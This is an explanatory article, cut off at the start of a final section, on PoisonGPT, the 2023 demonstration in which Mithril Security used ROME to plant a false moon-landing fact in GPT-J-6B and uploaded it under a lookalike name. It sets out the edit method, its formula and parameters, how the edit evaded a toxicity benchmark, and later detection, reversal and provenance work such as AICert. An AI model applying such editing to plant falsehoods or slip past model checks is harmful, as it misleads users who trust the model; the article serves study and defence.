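# Daniel Huynh and PoisonGPT: a 2023 demonstration of tampering with an open AI model

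## Daniel Huynh, Mithril Security and how a fact in a language model can be edited

In July 2023 Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin, of the Paris start-up Mithril Security, altered the free language model GPT-J-6B so that it named the wrong man as the first on the moon. They uploaded the copy to the website Hugging Face under the name of the research group that made the original, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. They wanted to show, as they explained in *PoisonGPT*, that people who download a model have no way to establish what data and training procedure produced it.

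Huynh, the company's chief executive, came to the subject from privacy engineering. He studied applied mathematics and data science at the École Polytechnique and business at HEC Paris. In an interview with AI Time Journal, *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*, he traced his interest to a 2019 workshop in Paris held by OpenMined, a non-profit community for privacy technology. He then wrote a series of articles for the community on a scheme for homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers that stay encrypted throughout (OpenMined, 2021). During a 2020 internship at Microsoft, under the chief technology officer of Microsoft France, he studied this technique alongside confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware-protected environments so the machine's operator cannot read it.

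While he was there, Huynh told the interviewer, he heard that a large health company had leaked data through a partner. He thought firms should be able to use an outside service without showing it their data, and that the technology for this existed but hardly any usable products did. He took the idea to Raphaël Millet, a consultant who helped banks adopt AI services and struggled to test outside products safely. Mehdi Bessaa joined as technical head, and the three founded Mithril Security in April 2021. Huynh's *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI* describes the aim as letting people use a provider's AI without exposing their data to the provider. According to a promotional HackerNoon profile from November 2022, the company had 15 employees and $1.4 million in early funding. Its first products protected users' data from whoever ran the model, while PoisonGPT concerned the risk that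 the model itself might harm the user.

### Weights, model hubs and hashes

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The result depends on the model's weights, which the *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, defines as numerical parameters that help determine the output. GPT-J-6B has about six billion weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a large body of text, and nobody can find a particular fact just by looking at the resulting numbers.

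Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that releasing such a model is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Most people who build on these models could not have made them. Training GPT-J-6B took roughly five weeks on a cluster of Google's specialised processors and 400 billion tokens of text, according to *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (2022). Fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little further on one's own material, is far cheaper. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces family trees of models fine-tuned from a common parent. Hugging Face is a model hub, a website where developers publish and download models. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and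 more than two million public models in 2025. By August 2026 the number of models had reached 2.96 million, and theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Users evidently converge on a few familiar names, which makes a familiar name worth imitating.

One safeguard for downloads is the hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. If EleutherAI publishes the hash of its model, anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and see whether the two match. But the user needs a trustworthy hash to compare with, because someone who uploads an altered model under a lookalike name can publish the correct hash of the altered file. A hash also doesn't show what data and code produced the weights.

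### Locating a fact

Huynh and Hardouin made their change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find out where a language model stores facts.

GPT-style models represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-J has 28). In each layer, two components add to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

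The team ran GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, on 1,000 statements that it completed correctly, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle, and recorded all the internal vectors. They then ran each statement again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject ("Space Needle"), and the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to about 8.5%. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the first run, at one token and one layer, to measure how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. When they restored the MLPs and attention separately, over ten consecutive layers at a time, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points at that token and attention only 1.6. GPT-J showed a similar pattern, though attention played a larger role in its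 first layers.

From this the team inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, repeated the tracing with three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, and got layers 16, 12 and 20. This variation makes it hard to say exactly where a fact is stored, but it matters less for editing, because Meng and colleagues conjectured from the start that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

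### The edit, step by step

An MLP has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a longer vector called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce the value, which the layer adds to the token's vector. ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values, where the key represents the subject and the value represents the information stored about it. Changing a fact requires the subject's key k*, a new value v*, and a way to alter W so that it maps k* to v*.

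To find k*, one runs the model on short texts that each start with a different random opening and end with the subject, then averages the keys at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. The varied openings make the edit hold in different contexts.

The method finds v* by optimisation. With all the model's weights frozen, it searches for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP's output at the subject's last token, makes the desired false answer as probable as possible. It also penalises drift from the model's original continuation of "[subject] is a". Without a constraint like this, an edit meant to move a landmark to another city might also stop the model from describing it as a landmark.

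The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols are these:

- W is the original matrix and W' the edited one.
- k* is the subject's key and v* the new value. Wk* is the value that the original matrix gives for k*.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys already in use. It records how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys that the model produced on Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
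- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- L is a column vector: the gap between the wanted value and the present one, divided by a single number that scales the correction to the right size.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Let V hold the values that belong to the keys in K, and assume that W already minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². The edited matrix W' must keep this error as small as possible while satisfying W'k* = v* exactly. Lagrange multipliers give (W' − W)C = Lk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ from the right gives the update. The update is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column times one row, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains. In general, it changes every entry of W slightly.

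A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself, and let k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,2). The gap v* − Wk* is (−1,2) and the divisor is 1, so L = (−1,2). The new matrix W' has rows (0,0) and (2,1) and returns (0,2) for k*, as intended. The key (0,1), at right angles to k*, still returns (0,1). But the key (0.6,0.8), which overlaps with k*, used to return itself and now returns v*. In general, the edit changes the output for a key k by L times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the output stays the same only when (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk is zero. Prompts about related subjects tend to produce overlapping keys, so the edit can affect them too.

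The matrix C is meant to limit the damage. Suppose the stored keys are (1,0), (0,1) and nine copies of (0.6,0.8), which gives C the rows (4.24,4.32) and (4.32,6.76). The same edit now moves the output for (0.6,0.8) only to about (0.51,0.98). But the output for (0,1), which did not change before, moves to about (0.64,−0.28). The formula reduces changes in the directions that ordinary text uses often, but allows larger changes in rarer ones.

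### Test results on GPT-J

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 records from CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled to test such edits. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to other wordings. For neighbouring facts, the true answer should remain more probable. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the model should still prefer Paris for the Louvre. They compared ROME with methods including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, a constrained version that caps how far any weight may move, and MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes.

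| GPT-J, % of cases | Edit succeeds | Paraphrases follow | Neighbouring facts stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Getting a model to repeat a falsehood is evidently easy, since every method did it. ROME differed from the others because the falsehood survived rewording while most neighbouring facts stayed unchanged, which is what someone hoping to plant a lie unnoticed would want. The falsehood also appeared in free text. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-J described Edinburgh's castle as part of the island's surroundings. Neighbouring facts did suffer somewhat, scoring about four points lower than in the unedited model. Editing is also quick, and on the smaller GPT-2 XL, one edit took about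 two seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Limits of the method

The team acknowledged that ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, so altering both takes two edits. The team had not examined logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warned that people could use direct editing to add "malicious misinformation" to a model, more than a year before Huynh and Hardouin did so as a demonstration.

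Later tests have found lower success rates. The CounterFact criterion compares two probabilities, which is an easier test than having the model produce the answer unaided. Many subsequent studies also made the test easier by feeding the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest, and by cutting the output off at the right length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the models answer freely. With a refined variant of ROME on the newer model Llama-3-8b, success fell from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact, and from 98.7% to 69.1% on a set of everyday questions. These figures are not for GPT-J, but they suggest that the near-perfect scores overstate how well the method works. Even so, a forger who needs only one falsehood can check the model's answers after an edit and try again if it failed.

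There is also reason to doubt that ROME stores a new fact the way training would have. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared among the model's ten leading candidates at layer 39, but after it, "Germany" already led at layer 24. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that switching off selected weights in edited copies of the same model restored the original fact in roughly 75 to 90% of cases, so the old association apparently survives the edit.

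The same study found that ROME edits also reduced general language ability. Mean perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5. Meng and colleagues had seen almost no change in GPT-J's fluency, but their measure mainly detects repetitive text and would miss many other problems. Some single edits make a model unusable. When Benz and colleagues edited a model to place China in Antarctica, perplexity rose fiftyfold. This happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, because the divisor in the formula for L then falls far outside its usual range and the update becomes enormous. A longer subject, such as a phrase about the first man on the moon, does not meet that condition.

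Repeated edits do even more harm. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a shift that is negligible in a high-variation direction can be many times larger than the normal signal in a low-variation one. They present this as a testable hypothesis, and their measurements fit it reasonably well. On a model built for reasoning, ten successive ROME edits lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.74 points, and a hundred brought it close to zero. This damage rules out ROME as a way to keep a model up to date, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to change a single answer.

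## PoisonGPT: the altered model, its upload and what the test showed

### The edit and the upload

Huynh and Hardouin built their account around one false answer from a chatbot that an imaginary school uses to teach history. The school hears good things about GPT-J-6B, downloads it from Hugging Face and shares it with its students. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the chatbot names Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space but never went to the moon. Its answer to a second question looks correct, so the school has little reason to suspect the model.

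The two made the altered copy by taking the original from EleutherAI's page and giving the ROME code a sentence frame ("The [subject] was"), the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer "Yuri Gagarin". The student's question uses different words, so the edit affected more than the exact sentence they used, as ROME's high paraphrase scores on GPT-J would suggest. They also wrote that the model operates accurately on all prompts except the target one, but a single correct answer could not show that. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, ROME edits did some damage to neighbouring facts.

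They then uploaded the copy from a new account named EleuterAI. They described this step as optional and conceded that it is easy to defend against. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the trick works only on people who mistype or misread the name.

Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, wrote to both companies about the upload. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page carried a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The notice did not mention that the model would give a false answer. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository.

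In a note added to their post, Huynh and Hardouin said Hugging Face removed the model because the two had publicly admitted it was malicious. They directed anyone who still wanted to test it to a copy under their company's name. If their explanation is right, the removal doesn't show how long a similar model would have stayed online if nobody had announced it.

### One benchmark

Huynh and Hardouin wanted to show that their altered model would get through even if a model hub tested every model before publishing it. They ran the original and the altered copy on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, and the accuracy of the two differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that the copy would have passed any threshold that the original passed.

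That is true of a threshold on ToxiGen, but ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and there is no reason to expect an edit about the moon landing to change how a model judges an insult. The result shows that the edit caused no damage broad enough to affect this task. It does not show whether a test of factual knowledge would have caught the false answer, and they reported no such test.

Simple arithmetic supports their conclusion better. Suppose a hub used a factual test of 1,000 questions, one of them about the moon landing. The altered model's wrong answer would lower its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish a tampered model from an unaltered one. If the test had no question about the moon landing, the edit might not affect the score at all. Huynh and Hardouin came close to this argument when they wrote that hubs would struggle to balance false alarms against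 missed cases, and that the community would have to keep devising new benchmarks.

Later writers have made the result sound broader than it was. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tampering with the component that retrieves documents for a language model, cites PoisonGPT as evidence that such edits "can pass standard benchmarks" with an accuracy loss below 0.1%. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* also reports that the model "passed benchmarks". The exaggeration began with the original post, whose subtitle described the model as "undetected by standard benchmarks" although the post reports only one, ToxiGen.

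Asking a model about particular facts is a more promising way to detect tampering than looking at its overall score. Gradient Defense repeated the edit on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, and objected that such edits work in only one direction, a limit that Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged. It proposed regularly testing models with questions. The limit could help testers, because a model that names Gagarin as the first man on the moon may still answer correctly when the question starts from Gagarin or Armstrong, and the contradiction would reveal the edit. However, the tester has to ask about the right subject, and a forger can choose among millions of facts.

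The method works best for someone with a narrow purpose, such as a school that could check the few hundred facts in its history syllabus. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a list of security risks for applications built on language models, similarly recommends adversarial testing of third-party models, especially for their planned uses. It also warns that people can fine-tune a model to get past published benchmarks.

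### Hugging Face's reply and Huynh's answers

Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content breaches the company's content policy. She also said that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement for Mithril. The article called PoisonGPT both a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt", and Mithril's post ended by inviting readers to join the waiting list for AICert, the company's planned tool for proving where a model comes from. But Tousignant agreed that the provenance of models and data is a key issue, and that existing ways of examining a model can miss critical aspects of its behaviour.

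Tousignant thought the demonstration had really shown how little users can find out about training data. This fits the case only partly, because ROME changed the weights after training. Even a complete description of GPT-J's training data would not have exposed the edit unless the description was verifiably tied to one exact set of weights, which Tousignant also called for. She added that Hugging Face's procedures already limited how far such a model could spread. The low download count is consistent with that, but it may equally reflect an obscure account and a page stating that it was not the real EleutherAI.

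Huynh played down the harm. He was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded the model knew it had been altered and wanted to study it, and he thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in a product. He also said it was highly unlikely that people had left out the "h" by accident and used the model unknowingly. Mithril had exchanged several messages with Hugging Face beforehand without mentioning the planned upload. Huynh justified this by saying that the model was mostly educational and had little impact, since it was not very powerful and differed from the original only in the moon-landing fact. He said that, in retrospect, more coordination could have helped "to properly market our findings".

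In the post, by contrast, Huynh and Hardouin had called the consequences of model poisoning "potentially enormous" and imagined a state or a large organisation corrupting models worldwide and "shaking entire democracies". The two positions are compatible because they concern different models and different routes to the user. Huynh was talking about one weak model with a harmless error, uploaded under a misspelt name. He and Hardouin were warning about an attacker with the resources to push a model to the top of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, where people would choose it for its performance, without the need for a misspelt name. Such a model might also put hidden weaknesses into the code it writes for programmers.

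The demonstration supports only part of that warning. It showed that two people with few resources could use published code to insert a falsehood into a model, and that a hub would host the result. They did not try to make the model popular, and Huynh's remark about the missing "h" suggests that their impersonation would have fooled few people. They also did not test whether a model with planted falsehoods could change what large numbers of people believe.

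### Finding an edit in the weights

Huynh and Hardouin wrote that evaluation could hardly detect a ROME edit. Researchers have since looked for traces of such edits in the model's weights.

Someone who also has the original model can find the alteration easily, because subtracting one set of weights from the other would show a change in a single matrix. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the edited information from the weight update, with high success rates. The paper treats this mainly as a privacy problem, because developers use editing to erase personal data from models, but it also suggests that auditors could check whether an update contains only the corrections its maker claims. It also proposes a way to camouflage edits, which forgers could presumably use too.

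A school that downloaded only the altered copy would have no original model to compare it with. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues addressed this harder case in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, and one of their tests, which used single ROME edits on GPT-J, closely matches PoisonGPT.

Their first method is meant to identify the false answer. They insert an edited matrix into the model, feed the model five fixed, meaningless tokens, and train the other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the false answer that belongs to that matrix. They repeat this with 600 edited matrices. The trained model can then produce the planted answer from an edited matrix that wasn't used in training, without anyone having to guess the question. The team thinks the method works mainly because ROME makes the new answer far more probable than a normally learned one.

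Their second method tries to undo the edit. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit adds one unusually strong rank-one piece, which tends to end up among the largest, so removing the first few should remove the edit. Suppose the original matrix has 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit raises the 1 to 10. Removing the largest piece, which is now the 10, leaves 3, 2 and 0. This removes the edit but also loses the original 1.

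Real models behave similarly. After the team removed the 14 largest pieces from the edited GPT-J matrices, the false answer remained in only 2.3% of cases, but the original answer returned in only 80%. Removing only two pieces restored it in 72.9%. In one example, an edited GPT-J gave McLaren as the broadcaster Huw Edwards's employer, and after the repair it gave the BBC again.

| ROME edits, % of cases | False answer named | False answer named, new types of fact | Original answer restored |
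|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 |

The last column gives the best result for each model over up to 15 removed pieces, which slightly overstates how well the method works, since an auditor would not know in advance how many to remove. The first method does somewhat worse on the two newer models. The second does as well on Llama 3 as on GPT-J and worse only on Qwen2.5. The first method also has a practical weakness, because the team produced its practice edits from unaltered models, and an auditor who has an unaltered model can simply compare the files. It also yields only the answer, so for PoisonGPT it would probably have produced Gagarin's name, and the auditor would still have had to work out which question leads to it.

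An auditor first has to suspect that a model has been edited. To look for signs of an edit, the team had models continue 100 ordinary text passages with between zero and 15 of the largest pieces removed, and counted the different continuations of each passage. The unedited GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations per passage, while edited copies averaged 2.46. The gap was smaller on Llama 3, with 1.36 for the unedited model and 1.84 for edited copies. These are averages over many edits, and judging a single downloaded model would require a known rate of false alarms.

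Different edits also seem to depend on the same part of the edited matrix. *One Mask to Rule Them All* recovered original facts by switching off a single pattern of weights, and the same pattern worked on most edits that were not used to find it. Applying the pattern during editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%. A defender could therefore look for one shared mechanism instead of a separate trace for every possible lie.

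*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier could recognise ROME edits with high accuracy from a model's outputs and internal vectors, but concludes that detection generalises poorly. It also describes changes to the weights as difficult to undo without the original model. The GPT-J results show that this is too pessimistic for single rank-one edits, although one in five of the original answers was not recovered.

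General-purpose AI models can also give limited help with the search. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave leading models the weights of small language models as plain text and asked them to find the poisoned one without running any code. OpenAI's Astra picked out a model poisoned during training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven. No model could identify the bad behaviour or the input that triggered it. In the fine-tuned case, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the token that ends a text and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early. The results may not apply to ROME edits, which were not tested and which concentrate the change in one matrix rather than spreading it over all the weights as fine-tuning does.

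Even a perfect detector of edits would not show whether an edit was malicious. People also use ROME to correct outdated facts, and the mathematics of the edit is the same whether the new answer is true or false. One aim of Red Hat's *LLM Forensics*, a joint project with Brno University of Technology that began in 2025 and cites PoisonGPT, is to distinguish malicious edits from legitimate ones. A simpler rule may work for open-weight models. A copy presented as EleutherAI's original should contain no edits, so finding one is reason enough to reject it.

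### Malicious uploads on model hubs

Most of the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face attack the user's computer. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe running a scanner for over three months on a copy of the site inside the Chinese financial company Ant Group. The scanner checked 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,800, along with nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

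Of the 91 models, 76 used variants of pickle, a Python file format that can execute code as soon as someone opens the file. The other 15 hid code in a custom layer of the Keras framework. The scanner extracts any code from such files without running them and traces what it would do, such as collecting login details and sending them to an outside server. Manual review showed that some of the flagged code was researchers' proof-of-concept work, so the number of real attacks is lower than the total.

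The account star23 had uploaded ten of the models. They had a "for research use" label and a warning against downloading, much like the notice on the EleuterAI page. But when Zhao and colleagues examined them, the models connected to outside servers and could give someone else control of the user's machine, so a research label evidently doesn't guarantee harmless intent.

The scanner looks for code, so it would not have detected the false claim about Gagarin landing on the moon. Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face developed to hold only numbers, has the same limitation. It prevents a model file from running code but, as Dai and colleagues point out, offers no protection when the numbers themselves are the problem. The count of 91 therefore does not measure how many models with altered facts are in circulation. The security company Barracuda stated in a September 2025 blog post that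 there was no confirmed case of an attacker releasing a poisoned model to the public. That is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone checks uploaded models for false facts.

Impersonation looked like the least convincing part of PoisonGPT in 2023, but it has since worked on a large scale. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The impostors had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added a file that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face then disabled access to the fake version.

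The fake had appeared among the site's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, gives 244,000 and reports that the site also removed linked malicious repositories. There were probably far fewer victims, since HiddenLayer at first described the downloads as "likely artificially inflated". But inflated numbers can themselves attract users. Huynh and Hardouin had imagined a similar route, in which a model reaches people through its ranking, although these attackers still relied on OpenAI's name and used ordinary malware.

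### The entries in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

Two widely used security references include PoisonGPT and classify it differently. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, labels each case study "Exercise" or "Incident". Tests by security researchers usually count as exercises, while incidents include the 2016 campaign by 4chan users that led Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS records, lists PoisonGPT as an exercise with seven steps and Hugging Face users as the target. It also includes a later ATLAS case about deceptive organisation accounts on Hugging Face, in which a researcher used the free tool EasyEdit to put false facts into Llama-2-7b.

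OWASP, by contrast, describes PoisonGPT as "an actual attack" that bypassed Hugging Face's safety features by changing the model's parameters. The ATLAS label fits better, because Huynh and Hardouin published their method and announced what they had done. It is also unclear which safety features OWASP means. Huynh and Hardouin did not report defeating any check on how models behave, and wrote only that one could imagine Hugging Face introducing one. The site did restrict who could upload under EleutherAI's name, and they avoided that restriction by registering a different name.

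## AICert: proving which code and data produced a model

Huynh and Hardouin planned AICert because they believed that developers could not prove a model's origin just by publishing its code and data.

### Why open source is not enough

In *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, Huynh and Hardouin made the argument with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice gives Bob a model M, code C and dataset D, and tells him she made M by running C on D. Bob runs C on D himself, and if he gets exactly M he can believe her, because different code or data would almost certainly have produced different weights. He can then inspect C and D to decide whether to trust M.

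In practice Bob is unlikely to get M. Training starts from random numbers and takes its examples in a random order, and the graphics processors (GPUs) can add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. If Bob's weights differ from Alice's, he can't tell whether she lied. Retraining is also expensive. Huynh and Hardouin put the cost of reproducing Meta's Llama 65B at $5 million. They concluded that claims about a model's origin are "non-falsifiable", meaning that an honest developer cannot prove that a dataset was clean, and nobody can refute a dishonest one who credits a poisoned model to a respectable source.

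The randomness is less of an obstacle than they thought. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem and points to researchers who recorded the random choices, replaced the unpredictable GPU routines and reproduced seven models exactly. But the developer has to prepare for this from the start, and Bob may need the same type of processor and software versions. Cost is still an obstacle, and Hatta writes that at 2026 prices it would not be meaningful to demand full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model from most developers.

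Few developers disclose as much as Alice does. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models which found that training datasets were disclosed for only 14% of them, so for the rest Bob has no dataset D to start from.

Huynh and Hardouin considered poisoned models a greater danger than prompt injection, in which someone words an input so that a model ignores its instructions. They compared the two in *Attacks on AI Models*, using the example of a bank's customer-service chatbot. A customer who tricks the chatbot into revealing its instructions affects only their own session. A chatbot built on a poisoned model could direct every customer who asks about investments to an address that the attacker owns.

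This comparison assumes that the attacker is the customer and that the chatbot only gives advice. Huynh and Hardouin stated the second assumption and argued that many chatbots don't need to do more. The ranking may not hold where these assumptions fail, because a chatbot that reads e-mails or web pages can pick up instructions planted by an outsider, and one that can transfer money can do serious harm in a single session.

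### Checking a training run with software

Bob can test Alice's claim without repeating the whole training run. Huynh and Hardouin described two checks that take less computation, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). In both, the developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

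In segment retraining, Bob starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares his weights with Alice's. He measures the distance between the two sets of weights and divides it by the average distance the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint. If the ratio is below a chosen tolerance, he accepts the segment.

The other check uses memorisation. A model usually predicts a text better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

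memorisation of a text = average loss on unseen texts − loss on that text,

where loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse. In their experiments with GPT-2 and a family of models called Pythia, memorisation of a batch of data was highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it. Checkpoints that they faked by blending two real ones lacked this pattern. Testing 1% of the data costs about 1.3% as much as the original training.

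Alice might still try to arrange her data so that a false dataset appears to produce the right weights. To prevent this, the protocol derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single bit of the dataset changes both.

Neither check is well suited to finding a model like PoisonGPT. Bob can't test for memorisation of texts that Alice has hidden from him, and retraining helps only if he picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs) or small changes to the weights.

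Suppose, for example, that the last segment moves the weights by 10 units and hardware noise puts Bob's result 1 unit away from Alice's, a ratio of 0.1. If Alice then makes an edit of 0.5 units, the ratio rises to about 0.15 at most, and a tolerance of 0.2 would not catch the edit. Choi and colleagues did not test ROME, but its edits could well be small by this measure because it changes only one matrix.

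Bob also needs suitable hardware and access to Alice's data and weights, which many companies would refuse to share. Huynh and Hardouin conceded that software checks could miss a tiny amount of extra data and proposed secure hardware instead.

### Attestation and AICert's workflow

AICert relies on attestation, in which a hardware-backed component signs a statement about the software a machine has loaded. AICert uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which most servers have. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that a machine with a TPM hashes its firmware, boot loader and other critical files as it starts, and the TPM stores the results in a set of registers.

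Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. The TPM combines each new measurement with what is already there:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. If someone replaces the operating system, the value changes, and software loaded later has no practical way to restore the expected one. On request, the TPM issues a "quote", a list of the register values signed with a key that outsiders cannot copy.

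AICert extends this record from the machine's software to the model. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the *AICert* (2023) code repository describe the steps:

1. The developer writes a configuration file that names the base model, the dataset and the training settings, with the model and dataset pinned to exact versions. The sample file fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on a small set of instructions.
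2. AICert rents a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from a fixed operating-system image. Registers 0 to 3 record the firmware, and register 4 records the core of the operating system.
3. The AICert server downloads the base model and the data and enters their hashes in register 14. Register 15 holds a hash of the server's own certificate.
4. Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, trains the model without a connection to the outside, so it cannot fetch other models or data.
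5. AICert hashes the finished weights and enters the result in register 8.
6. The TPM signs the register values, and AICert returns them to the developer as a certificate.

This avoids Bob's problem because nobody has to repeat the training. The certificate records the weights that one run produced, regardless of any randomness in that run.

A user's copy of AICert can check the signature and the boot measurements automatically. It has no expected values for registers 8, 14 and 15, so users have to check those themselves by comparing them with the hashes of the model and data. Someone who skips this step learns only that AICert trained some model on some data.

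Users no longer have to take the developer's word for what went into the fine-tuning, but the "irrefutable proof" that Mithril Security advertises still depends on trusting the cloud provider and Mithril itself. The cloud provider runs the machine and supplies a virtual TPM, so a dishonest provider could sign false measurements. Mithril's operating-system image, server and verification software could contain backdoors, and the company asked the community to inspect the published code.

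### The file, the publisher and the training

Someone who downloads a model can use a hash to check that the file is the one the publisher released, a digital signature to check who the publisher is, and a provenance certificate such as AICert's to check how the model was made.

For PoisonGPT, a hash would have been enough, because EleutherAI's original was public on the same website for comparison.

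A signature ties a file to whoever holds a private key, so users don't have to find the right hash for every file. Huynh and Hardouin could not have signed their model as EleutherAI, but they could have signed it as EleuterAI, and a school that overlooked the missing letter in the account name might overlook it in the signature too. The check works reliably only if the school already has the correct identity from another source.

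AICert would have been the least useful of the three. It covers only fine-tuning, so it could not have certified the original GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained from scratch. A forger could not have obtained a certificate for a ROME edit either, because AICert runs only Axolotl. But since the genuine model had no certificate, the lack of one on the copy would not have warned anyone.

Suppose a company downloads the poisoned copy and fine-tunes it with AICert to make a history tutor. AICert hashes the copy as an input, trains it and issues a valid certificate. The certificate records the base model but doesn't show that it was poisoned. A careful user could again compare hashes and find that the copy doesn't match EleutherAI's model. That check would miss a falsehood planted by EleutherAI itself, because the hashes would match.

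### The claim that a certificate rules out backdoors

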